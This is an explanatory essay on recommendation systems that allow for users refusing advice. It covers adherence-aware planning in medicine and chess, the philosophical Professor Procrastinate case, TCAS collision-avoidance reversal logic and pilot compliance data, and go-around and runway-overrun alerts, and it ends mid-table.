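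The second simulation follows a patient through five levels of illness, with death as a sixth state. The doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose, and lower doses earn a higher reward because they are less invasive. With full adherence, the best policy is the low dose at the two mildest levels and the high dose at the other three.

| Doctor's habit | Adherence above which the ordinary best policy is the right advice | Largest loss from ignoring refusal |
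|---|---|---|
| Always low dose | 82% | 6.52% |
| Always medium dose | 51% | 0.97% |
| Always high dose | 20% | Close to 0% |

What the user does after refusing therefore matters as much as how often they refuse. An assistant can safely make its first recommendation without allowing for refusal if the doctor errs towards the high dose, but not if the doctor undertreats severe illness.

The best field evidence comes from a warehouse where Alibaba's software told workers which box to use for each order, and they sometimes chose another. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendation for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule it. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, this reduced non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because the original software did not account for items that fold or compress.

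### Estimating adherence

A single value of θ for every situation is unrealistic, so the model can let θ vary by state and by action. Doctors may be more likely to overrule software when a patient is critically ill, and a small change of dose is easier to accept than a large one. If the assistant knows only a range for θ, it can guard against the worst case by planning for the lowest value. In the five-state example, a range of 80% to 100% would lead it to recommend the habit, giving up a possible gain of 0.05 to avoid a possible loss of 0.04.

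The model also assumes that a user who doesn't follow the advice does exactly what they would usually do. But a driver told to slow to a particular speed may slow down only half as much. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by giving every possible action a probability that depends on the recommendation and the circumstances.

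The problem is harder when a recommendation can affect whether the user follows later ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expected a model of this effect to be intractable for complex problems with many stages. Two later papers attempt such a model for medical treatment by tracking each patient's engagement. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), a demanding recommendation can wear a patient out and make the next refusal more likely, while success can build confidence and make it less likely. The software has to learn how each patient responds during treatment. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) uses a similar model to decide how burdensome a treatment to offer, and tests it on simulated patients. In both papers, a lighter first recommendation may be worthwhile because it keeps the patient willing to listen to the second.

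Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues tested a related idea on people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026). A chess engine chooses its best move by assuming perfect play afterwards, which a weaker player may not manage. The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would continue. The model then chose the move that gave that player the best expected result. In simulations with one advised move, this approach did over 2% better than the engine's move for players rated 800, but only about 0.3% better for players rated 2400. When advice was frequent enough, the engine's moves did better at every rating, because the player's own mistakes had less influence on the game.

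Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players for 600 games. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for them than after the engine's move, and at the lowest ratings the gap exceeded 35 percentage points. The strongest players showed no difference. These gaps overstate the usual benefit because the researchers had selected positions where they expected a gap of at least 20 points. Players also started after the advised move had been played, so they could not refuse it. The experiment supports the point about State 2, that good advice can lead people into situations they handle badly, but it did not test how advice should allow for refusal.

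### Advice that makes disagreement costly

Advice can change how the user feels about making a mistake, as well as what the user knows or does. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe action and a risky one and suffers an extra personal penalty for an error made against advice. The penalty may come from an audit or a lawsuit. It may also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may treat the recommended action as the point of comparison.

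Suppose an unnecessary test costs 1 and a missed disease costs 4. A doctor should skip the test if the chance of disease is no more than 20%, where the expected cost of either choice is 0.8. In general the threshold is

c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

where c_I is the cost of playing safe unnecessarily, c_II is the cost of a risk that goes wrong, and Δ_II is the extra cost of taking that risk against advice. If the software recommends the test and a missed disease would then feel twice as bad, Δ_II is 4 and the threshold falls to 11%. A doctor who has taken the advice into account and still puts the chance at 15% will order a test that the patient doesn't need.

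McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty for being wrong against a recommendation increases adherence and makes decisions worse. In some cases, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. For example, a doctor working alone might err in 10 cases out of 100, while their software errs in 40. If the doctor is never completely certain and is afraid enough of being wrong against advice, they will always follow the software and make its 40 errors.

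One remedy is to give the intimidating recommendation less often. Another is to let the software answer "don't know" in borderline cases, leaving the doctor to use their own judgement. With that third answer, a designer can always make the doctor and software together perform at least as well as the better of the two would alone. This assumes that nobody is penalized for an error made after the software abstains, and that the doctor interprets the abstention correctly.

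Other systems withhold advice for different reasons. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) weights the expected benefit of contradicting an expert by the estimated chance that the expert will accept the advice, and also accounts for the burden of giving it. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) considers messages that tell builders to rest in the shade or drink water. Workers who trust the system are more likely to comply, and the system can stay silent even when it detects a significant drop in a worker's health. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes software that learns when to show people extra information, and reports that the software helped more when people followed the advice.

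Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model suggests that raising adherence is always worthwhile once the advice allows for refusal, because a refusal in the model is only a return to habit and contains no information. McLaughlin and Spiess's concern about excessive obedience limits this conclusion. Their decision-maker knows things that the software does not, and pressure to comply wastes that knowledge. Kesavan and Kushwaha's field experiment at an automotive parts retailer supports both views. Merchants overrode the software's recommendations 71.24% of the time, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were growing.

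### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about a person's own duties. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, though only his own procrastination would stop him. That would be worse than declining and letting the editor ask someone else.

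Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline, because they judge each option by what he would in fact do after taking it. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Jackson and Pargetter also hold that he ought to accept and write the review, even though he ought not to accept. The two claims are consistent because the first compares whole courses of action and the second compares only accepting with declining.

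Possibilism has the awkward consequence that the professor ought to do something that will predictably lead to the worst result. Actualism is also awkward, because he could then use his own laziness as an excuse, and a less conscientious person would have fewer duties.

The professor's choice has the same structure as the five-state example, with accepting as State 2 and declining as State 3. An algorithm that assumes full adherence gives possibilist advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's algorithm gives actualist advice, except that it uses a probability of failure instead of treating failure as certain. But an adviser is in a different position from the professor. The editor cannot make him write the review, so even a possibilist can agree that the editor should invite someone else. A designer who chooses what software will recommend is in much the same position. The difficulty arises when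 the software tells the professor that he ought to decline, because he can reasonably answer that he could just write the review.

Some philosophers, including Douglas Portmore, take a middle position and ask what the person can ensure by deciding now. The professor should accept if a firm decision today would get the review written, and decline if he would procrastinate whatever he decided. This suggests that an assistant should try to settle the later step along with the first. For example, a doctor prescribing a drug that requires blood tests could book the tests at the same time, so the patient is less likely to abandon the plan halfway.

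### Does softened advice hide the best option?

If an assistant recommends the second-best plan because it expects the user to fail at the best one, users who would have succeeded may never learn about the better plan. Suppose 80% of users in the five-state example would carry out the better plan, and the other 20% would enter State 2 and then go wrong. Recommending the better plan to everyone returns 0.45 on average, and recommending the habit returns 0.5. The habit is the better single recommendation, but it gives each reliable user 0.05 less and each unreliable user 0.45 more. The reliable users have not agreed to this trade, and they probably assume the assistant has told them the best option it knows.

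The assistant may also underestimate how often users follow its advice and never find out. It will then keep recommending what they already do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when advice matches a user's habit, nobody can tell whether the user followed it.

Their model also sets no minimum level of safety for recommendations. At a low enough adherence level, the best recommendation is the user's own habit, however dangerous. In the model, recommending the habit does no harm because the user would have followed it anyway. In practice, the user and anyone who later reads the record may take the recommendation as approval.

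The assistant can state both plans: "The new drug with weekly blood tests works best. If you are likely to miss the tests, stay on your present drug." The first sentence truthfully says which plan is best, and the second protects people who know they will miss the tests. If everyone in the example chose correctly, the average return would be 0.54, which is higher than with either recommendation alone.

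Whether the two-part advice is better depends on how well people can predict their own behaviour. If half of the unreliable users overestimate themselves and choose the better plan, the average falls to 0.495, slightly worse than recommending the habit to everyone. The two-part advice is better only if fewer than about 44% of them make that mistake. The Boston prescribers often promised monitoring and then skipped it, which is a discouraging precedent. The assistant could make the mistake less likely by explaining what happens to patients who start the drug and miss the tests, or by asking whether the user has managed similar tests before.

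Mentioning the easier plan may also tempt some reliable users to settle for it. This hardly matters in the example, because steering one unreliable user away from State 2 makes up for nine reliable users who choose the habit. But if a treatment is far better than the alternative and does little harm when patients abandon it, the assistant should put the best plan first and might not mention the easier one until the patient has refused.

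A pilot has no time to compare two plans, so the designers of collision-avoidance equipment have to decide in advance how much disobedience a single instruction should account for.

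## What does a collision-avoidance system do when a pilot flies the other way?

Early versions of TCAS II, the form of TCAS that issues resolution advisories, could not reverse an advisory when two equipped aircraft met, even if one crew was flying the wrong way. Version 7, completed in 2000, added that ability, but its calculations were still based on the assumption that a disobedient crew was about to obey. Version 7.1 drops that assumption once the aircraft's movement contradicts it.

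### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track them. For each aircraft, it calculates tau, the time left until closest approach (Chludzinski, 2009, *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator Model*). In the simplest case, tau is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two airliners eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. TCAS issues an advisory when tau falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, and the aircraft are on course to pass too close in height.

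TCAS chooses a direction by simulating a climb and a descent and comparing how far apart the two aircraft would be at closest approach. It normally picks the direction that gives more room, but favours one that doesn't take the aircraft through the other's height. It then picks the mildest instruction that gives enough separation, such as "level off" for an aircraft climbing towards another.

If the other aircraft also carries TCAS II, the first unit to select a direction sends it over the transponder link, and the second unit must select the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at once, the fixed addresses in their transponders determine which unit changes. TCAS repeats its calculations every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

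The simulated climb assumes a standard pilot, who does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. That adds about 480 feet per minute every second, so an aircraft in level flight reaches the usual target of 1,500 feet per minute about eight seconds after the advisory. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before closest approach, the aircraft will climb about 460 feet by then. If the other aircraft descends in the same way, they pass about 920 feet apart.

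Real pilots may do much less. The simulations in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) included a slow pilot who waits nine seconds and never exceeds 500 feet per minute. That pilot gains only about 130 feet in the same 25 seconds. A pilot who descends at the same rate as the other aircraft adds no separation.

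### How often pilots follow the advisory

The best public figures on how pilots respond come from EUROCONTROL's radar study, reported in full in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). The study used 12 months of recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues an advisory, the transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,256 first advisories this way and kept the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, because a pilot may have no chance to act on a shorter one.

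The first method compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required, at 8 and 12 seconds. Experts objected that this was unfair to a pilot who had to turn a steep descent into a climb. The second method therefore allowed for the aircraft's starting speed, the five-second delay and the 0.25 g acceleration.

| Response | First method, 8 s | First method, 12 s | Second method, 8 s | Second method, 12 s |
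|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The two methods differ most in how many pilots they count as flying the other way. The first counts 348 at eight seconds after the advisory, but 315 of them had an advisory to level off. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when it gets that advisory will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds later, even if the pilot responds exactly as the standard model assumes. The first method counts that pilot as flying the other way. The second counts only cases where the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction, and there were only nine among 894 advisories.

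Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the first method overcounts opposite responses, but say they would need recordings from the aircraft to confirm it. After the study's first edition, IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, repeated the 34% figure to pilots and controllers in a notice titled *TCAS Needs Your Help!* The figure does not show that a third of crews do what the Tupolev's crew did.

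Compliance with advisories to climb or descend was poor by both methods. Even by the second method, only 30% of pilots were following a climb advisory at eight seconds, and 34% a descend advisory. About 40% of pilots moved the right way but too weakly.

The second method's results also help show whether a pilot who has not responded after eight seconds is refusing or late. Among pilots told to climb or descend, 46 were doing nothing or moving the wrong way at eight seconds and still had the advisory at 12. Only one of them had begun to comply by then, and weakly. Among pilots told to level off, 14 had not responded at eight seconds, and 11 of them had begun to comply by 12. Four seconds is a short interval and the numbers are small, but they suggest that if a pilot has not begun to climb or descend after about ten seconds, it is reasonable to plan as if the pilot won't. A pilot who has not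 begun to level off is more likely to be late. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often wait to level off until they reach an altitude used by air traffic control.

The radar also updated only every four seconds, so the timing is approximate, and it cannot show why a pilot didn't respond. The data provide little evidence about how dangerous it was not to comply. Crews who flew opposite to a descent advisory passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 60 feet, compared with 407 feet for those who followed it, but these averages are based on only two and four cases, respectively. The pattern for level-off advisories was unclear, partly because many of those aircraft were going to level off 1,000 feet apart anyway.

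Other sources also report that many responses are wrong, but their figures differ. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alerts. Pilots reported fewer failures in the survey that EUROCONTROL ran with IATA, the airlines' association. The 3,800 respondents, from 95 countries, said they had not followed 15% of advisories. Pilots may not know that they responded too weakly, which would explain some of the gap.

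Better data may come from the airlines. IATA planned to add measures based on the second method to its flight-data dashboard in 2025, which would let participating airlines monitor their own crews' responses.

### Two encounters without a reversal

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing away from Tokyo while a DC-10 of the same airline was cruising towards the city. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. At the last moment, the 747's captain saw the DC-10 and dived. The aircraft missed each other by about 135 metres, and the dive injured about 100 people on the 747.

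The collision at Überlingen followed the same pattern 17 months later. As Zeitlin and colleagues observe, a reversal might have prevented both outcomes.

Zeitlin and colleagues knew of 12 incidents since the end of 2000 in which TCAS had failed to issue a necessary reversal in time, eight of them in Europe. Monitoring programmes found such cases wherever they looked. To estimate how often they happened when both aircraft had TCAS, a European team used the records of one large airline, which had two cases in 14 months. Its aircraft flew about 30,000 hours a month, which gives 4.7 cases per million flight hours. The team put the chance of a collision in each case at 0.46%. With 12.5 million flight hours a year over Europe, that comes to about one collision every four years.

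The forecast rests on only two cases, so the team's 95% confidence interval for the frequency of such cases is wide, from 0.57 to 17 per million hours. If the estimated chance of collision in each case is right, the true rate could be from about one collision in 30 years to one every year. Even so, the central estimate exceeded the level international standards allow for catastrophic hazards, and the accident at Überlingen had already happened.

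### The flaw in Version 7 and its repair

Version 7 of TCAS kept the direction of an advisory as long as its projection showed that the manoeuvre would work. The projection assumed that TCAS's own crew would follow the advisory, no matter how long they had been doing something else, but made no such assumption about the other aircraft.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height are both descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the first has an advisory to climb. The table shows their separation at closest approach under three assumptions. A crew that begins the original climb takes five seconds to react. A crew that receives a reversal takes 2.5 seconds, because AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* gives the standard international response time for reversals as half the usual one. For simplicity, either crew's aircraft then accelerates at 0.25 g.

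| Time left | Refusing crew starts to climb now | Neither crew changes | Obedient crew reverses now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 595 feet | 0 | 720 feet |
| 15 seconds | 345 feet | 0 | 470 feet |
| 10 seconds | 100 feet | 0 | 220 feet |
| 5 seconds | 0 | 0 | 25 feet |

In this simplified example, Version 7 on the refusing crew's aircraft uses the second column. With 20 seconds left, it projects nearly 600 feet of separation, so it does not change the advisory. Each second of refusal reduces the projected separation, and by the time the projection is dangerously small, a reversal can achieve much less. The third column shows the actual result if both crews carry on.

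Version 7 also required more than a minimal vertical separation between the aircraft to issue a reversal. The rule was least suitable when both aircraft were at the same height and moving in the same direction at similar speeds, as they nearly were at Überlingen.

European researchers proposed a two-part repair, Change Proposal 112 Enhanced (CP112E), which became part of Version 7.1. First, TCAS monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed after issuing an advisory. If the aircraft is moving against the advisory, TCAS projects its observed movement instead of assuming compliance. In the example, this means using the third column instead of the second, which shows that the present plan leads to a collision. Second, the repair relaxes the separation requirement so that TCAS can reverse the advisories even when the aircraft are level with each other.

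When TCAS reverses its advisories, it recalculates the manoeuvres for both aircraft on the assumption that the crew will keep refusing. The calculation requires the aircraft's flight path but not the crew's reason for refusing, because the safe manoeuvre for the other aircraft is the same whether the crew misheard the advisory or chose to follow the controller.

The calculation still depends on an obedient crew changing direction quickly, which may not happen. Michalski and Drozdowski found only five reversals among the second advisories in their sample. Of the two crews told to reverse into a climb, one responded too weakly and the other moved the opposite way. Of the three told to reverse into a descent, two followed the advisory and one exceeded the required rate. Five cases are too few to establish how often crews follow reversals, but if crews often respond weakly, simulations with standard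 pilots will overstate the benefit.

### What happened in the tests

Zeitlin and colleagues report simulations by several teams, each covering many encounters between pairs of aircraft. The main measure was the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the probability of such an event with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 10% means TCAS prevents nine in ten of these events.

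MITRE, a US research organisation, used a model of American airspace. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, used a European model and one from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. In the cases of disobedience, one pilot ignored TCAS and stayed on the path the model had set.

| Model | Both pilots comply, either version | One ignores TCAS, Version 7 | One ignores TCAS, repaired version |
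|---|---|---|---|
| US (MITRE) | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European (Lincoln Laboratory) | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO (Lincoln Laboratory) | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The repair reduced risk in every model when one pilot refused, and it made almost no difference when both complied. But it removed only a small part of the risk that the refusal added, so getting the first crew to comply would have helped far more. In the US model, one pilot's refusal raised the risk ratio by 7.4 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by 1.6 points, or about 22% of the increase. The corresponding share was 14% in the European model and 25% in the ICAO model.

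The absolute risk ratios are less reliable than the direction of the change. A European team also tested the ICAO model with one pilot not responding, and the risk ratio fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, a 36% improvement. Lincoln Laboratory's risk ratios for the same model were much higher, but they also improved, by 24%.

Many encounters in these general models don't require a reversal even when one pilot ignores the advisory, so Lincoln Laboratory also tested 250,000 encounters designed to resemble Überlingen more closely. The repair reduced near mid-air collisions in these encounters by 46%. The reduction was about 50% in most altitude layers but only about 24% in the lowest, where TCAS issues its advisories 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach. If TCAS waits ten seconds to establish that a crew is refusing, only five to ten seconds remain. In the example above, a reversal that late would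 produce between 25 and 220 feet of separation. The reduction was also only about 10% when the responding pilot was slow.

Chludzinski tested the whole of Version 7.1 on about 8.4 million encounters generated by the FAA. Their manoeuvres were timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS, and some encounters were ones that no version could be expected to resolve. Chludzinski counted an encounter as a near-collision if the aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically. A "save" was an encounter that was a near-collision with Version 7 but not with Version 7.1.

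| Encounter | Saves | New near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

In the last group, the new version caused harm without preventing any. Most of these encounters involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when TCAS issued an advisory to go the other way. With a five-second delay and an acceleration of 0.25 g, a pilot who follows the advisory while climbing that fast needs more than 15 seconds to stop climbing. During that time, both aircraft may be moving in the same direction, and TCAS can wrongly classify the pilot as not complying and reverse an advisory that was about to work.

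Chludzinski did not regard these cases as a cause for alarm. In 21 of the 23, both aircraft reported their height in steps of 100 feet, which makes vertical speed harder to track, and Version 7.1 seldom operates with such transponders. The counts also come from deliberately difficult encounters, so they can't be converted into accident rates. But they show that when TCAS wrongly detects a refusal, the repair can endanger two crews who have both followed its instructions.

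The row for encounters with a single TCAS is relevant because crews sometimes get no advice even when their aircraft carries the equipment. In 14 days of radar data, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, 0.6% of the total, with TCAS set to warn of nearby traffic without issuing advisories. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. Another 1.4% of flights had TCAS out of service, switched off or not installed. Another aircraft's TCAS can't coordinate advisories with an aircraft in either group.

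The new "level off, level off" advisory in Version 7.1 also unexpectedly made refusals easier to detect. Some of the advisories it replaced required only a slower climb or descent. The new one requires the aircraft to stop climbing or descending, so TCAS can detect sooner that a crew has not complied. Chludzinski attributed 60 saves and 17 new near-collisions to this change, with most of the saves in encounters where one pilot ignored TCAS. A clear primary recommendation is therefore useful even when the user rejects it.

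The designers had also added rules to prevent reversals that reduced separation when both crews followed the system's instructions. In Lincoln Laboratory's early tests, these rules made performance worse in those same encounters. The original problem had appeared only in simulations, so the designers withdrew the rules and kept the part of the repair that addressed real incidents.

### When the repair is worthwhile

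Lincoln Laboratory compared the risk of airlines keeping Version 7 with the risk of their upgrading to the CP112E repair. With either choice, some near mid-air collisions would happen that the other would have prevented. How often pilots follow their advisories determines which choice is riskier.

If pilots follow every advisory, keeping Version 7 is safer than upgrading, though both risks are minute. Upgrading adds about one near mid-air collision in ten billion flight hours, and keeping Version 7 adds about one in ten trillion. When some pilots refuse, the risk from keeping Version 7 rises quickly to about seven times the risk from upgrading. The two risks are equal when pilots follow about 99% of advisories, so upgrading is worthwhile if compliance is lower than that.

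Version 7 would be justified only if pilots complied almost perfectly, and compliance in Europe is well below 99% by either of EUROCONTROL's methods. Even if every weak or excessive response counts as compliance, 10% of pilots under the second method still do not comply, because at eight seconds they are doing nothing or moving the wrong way.

Despite the crossover, some reversal rules would not be worthwhile at ordinary compliance levels. A system that reversed after three seconds would treat a normal reaction time as refusal and often change direction just as the crew began to obey. Version 7.1 does well partly because it rarely reverses. In MITRE's tests, the repair caused virtually no increase in reversals when both pilots complied, and when one did not, reversals were still a very small fraction of all advisories.

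### Planning for uncertain pilots from the start

TCAS Version 7.1 still assumes a standard pilot when it issues its first advisory, and departs from that assumption only after the aircraft's movement contradicts it. ACAS X, a newer family of systems that Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, allows for uncertainty about the pilot's response before issuing any advice, as adherence-aware optimisation does. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) sets out this approach, treating the encounter as a Markov decision process in which the pilot may respond early, late or not at all before the aircraft meet.

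The designers first assign a cost to each outcome. A near mid-air collision costs a great deal, while an alert, a stronger advisory or a reversal costs much less. A computer then works backwards from closest approach and calculates the lowest expected cost from every possible situation:

J(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′)]

The state s includes the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time left and the advisory already in force. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state will be s′, taking into account the chance that the pilot responds. J is the expected cost from that state onwards if the system gives the best advice at every step.

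The computer does this work before the equipment is installed and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current state about once a second, looks up a score for each available advisory, and selects the one with the best score. If a crew keeps descending after an advisory to climb, the next estimate will show the aircraft still descending, with less time to avoid a collision. The best advisory may then be the same climb, a faster climb, or a descent. The system can therefore change its advice without first determining that the crew has refused it.

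The calculation also affects the first advisory. Suppose a climb would give slightly more separation if the pilot obeyed promptly, but a descent would leave more room for a reversal if the pilot did not. Version 7.1 would tend to choose the climb. A system that accounts for the chance of delay may choose the descent, because it considers the possible need for a reversal when it selects the first advisory.

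The result depends on how accurately the pilot model describes real pilots. In a simple model, a pilot who hasn't yet responded has a one-in-six chance of starting in any given second. The average delay is then the usual five seconds, and about 16% of pilots will still not have started after ten. But under this model, a pilot who has ignored the advisory for 15 seconds is as likely to respond in the next second as one who has just heard it. The advice may still change because time is running out, but the model doesn't use the delay as evidence about how that pilot will respond.

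A designer could add a second type of pilot to the model, one who never responds. If 10% of pilots are of this type, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a pilot will never respond is 41% after ten seconds without a response and 63% after 15. The radar data support some such change for climb and descent advisories, since nearly all pilots who were not complying at eight seconds were still not complying at 12. For level-off advisories, the simpler model may be more accurate.

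Standards bodies published the specification for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2018. ACAS Xa can coordinate with aircraft that carry TCAS II, so airlines do not all have to switch at once. The user guide for the *TCAS RA pilot compliance online assessment tool* lists an ACAS Xa version alongside TCAS 7.0 and 7.1, so analysts can already assess how pilots respond to its advisories.

TCAS II still appears to be the normal equipment in 2026. An October feature in AVweb, apparently written by an equipment maker, describes it as the final line of defence and credits TCAS with preventing a collision between two passenger aircraft over Atlanta that summer. The feature proposes giving pilots a more precise display of surrounding traffic so they can resolve conflicts before an advisory is needed.

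### Reducing refusals

Clearer rules can also prevent some refusals. The Tupolev's manual was ambiguous about whether to follow the controller or TCAS, but the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) now says that pilots must follow advisories immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' association says that crews who have some reason not to comply should still never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. If a crew does nothing, the other aircraft may still have room to escape.

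Controllers can reduce the number of advisories that pilots have to follow. IFATCA advises controllers not to require a particular climb or descent rate all the way to the assigned level unless necessary, because pilots then can't reduce their rate as they approach it. A fast climb or descent to a level just below or above another aircraft can trigger a level-off advisory even when the crew intends to stop in time. Level-offs made up 65% of the first advisories in EUROCONTROL's study.

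Airbus has automated a similar precaution with its TCAS Alert Prevention function (TCAP), which reduces the aircraft's vertical speed earlier as it approaches its assigned level near other traffic. Airbus says this reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. If fewer advisories are unnecessary, pilots also have less reason to discount the next one.

On most airliners, the pilot responds to an advisory by disconnecting the autopilot and flying the manoeuvre by hand. With AP/FD TCAS, a function Airbus first put into service on the A380, an engaged autopilot adjusts the vertical speed to follow the advisory. If the autopilot is off, guidance bars on the pilot's display show how to fly the manoeuvre.

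The autopilot function should correct the most common failures. By EUROCONTROL's second method, 40% of pilots responded too weakly or not at all at eight seconds, and 1% moved the wrong way. An autopilot eliminates hesitation, misjudged rates and misheard instructions. Its benefit depends on how many of the weak and missing responses were mistakes rather than deliberate choices, and radar can't distinguish the two.

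The pilots can still refuse by disconnecting the autopilot. If the Tupolev had had this function engaged, it would have begun to climb, and the commander would have had to intervene to keep descending. That might have made him reconsider, or he might have overridden it at once. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in some military jets goes further by taking control from the pilot.

Automation may also make crews less ready for the advisories they still have to fly themselves. Some independent safety experts quoted by 50SkyShades blamed complacency and overreliance on cockpit automation for many of the errors reported in EUROCONTROL's earlier study. Robert Matthews, a former FAA safety analyst, said crews may not be emotionally ready to respond when something goes badly wrong. Airbus provides guidance on training crews both with and without the automatic function.

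An autopilot that always complies with TCAS may still meet an aircraft whose crew does not. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended. An autopilot would have done the same, and it too would have needed TCAS to reverse its advisory.

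## What happens when a pilot lands against advice or rejects a diversion airport?

When a crew ignores a collision warning, TCAS can still look for another manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft apart. Once a crew has landed with too little runway left, the aircraft can only help them stop. A crew that rejects a diversion airport usually has others within reach and several minutes to discuss them, so the assistant can normally suggest another.

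### Crews who continue an unstable approach

In a go-around, the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away, then tries again or goes elsewhere. Airlines require one when an approach is still unstable below a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. The main recommendation to go around is usually a company rule that pilots apply themselves, without software.

Pilots seldom follow the rule to abandon a landing and go around when their approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, cites estimates that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that 95% to 97% of those crews land anyway. At the upper end of both ranges, 100,000 approaches would include 4,000 unstable ones, of which 120 would end in a go-around. The estimates rest largely on sources from about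 2011, so today's rates may differ. When crews break the rule this often, a single refusal is almost no evidence of whether the rule was right in that case, as with drug alerts that prescribers nearly always dismiss.

The case for obeying the rule rests on accident data. Blajev and Curtis cite a Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway. According to the study, a go-around would have avoided 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis conclude that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents. This assumes the 83% applies to every approach and landing accident, about 65% of the total. If it applies only to runway excursions, about a third of the total, the estimate falls to 27%. Elsewhere the report cites a figure similar to the 83% for all approach and landing accidents, so the higher estimate may be sound. But both estimates are based only on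 accidents and leave out the many unstable approaches that end in a normal landing.

Going around can also be dangerous. Pilots reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a performance limit of the aircraft. Reviewers also examined 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports between 2000 and 2012, and judged 18 of them high-risk and 25 moderately risky. They did not select the cases at random, so these figures do not show how often go-arounds in general are risky. A crew should go around only if landing is more dangerous. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the Foundation's existing criteria may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and pilots told the project that they did not find current criteria realistic.

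To learn why crews continue unstable approaches, the consultancy Presage Group surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent one. If a pilot had both landed from such an approach and gone around in the past five years, the researchers randomly chose which event the pilot would describe. FlightGlobal reports that crews who landed scored lower on all nine measures of awareness and talked significantly less about possible threats. The survey relied on memory, though, so pilots who went around may remember noticing more danger because of how the flight ended.

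Blajev and Curtis suggest that automatic alerts could be the most effective way to improve these decisions. Alerts that predict where the aircraft will stop also cover cases the rule misses. In the Foundation's 16-year study, just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, and the problems began only during the landing.

### From "go around" to "brake"

Airbus's Runway Overrun Prevention System (ROPS) compares the aircraft's predicted stopping point with the end of the runway. *The Runway Overrun Prevention System* (Jacob, Lignée and Villaumé, 2009) describes the original version, for the A380. Starting at 500 feet above the ground, the system continuously calculates the landing distance from the wind and the aircraft's weight, speed, configuration and path. It makes one estimate for a dry runway and one for a wet runway, each with a margin for error.

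| Stage | Prediction | What ROPS does |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | The runway is long enough if dry, but not if wet | Shows an amber caution |
| In the air | The runway is too short even if dry | Shows a red warning, and below 200 feet repeats "runway too short" aloud |
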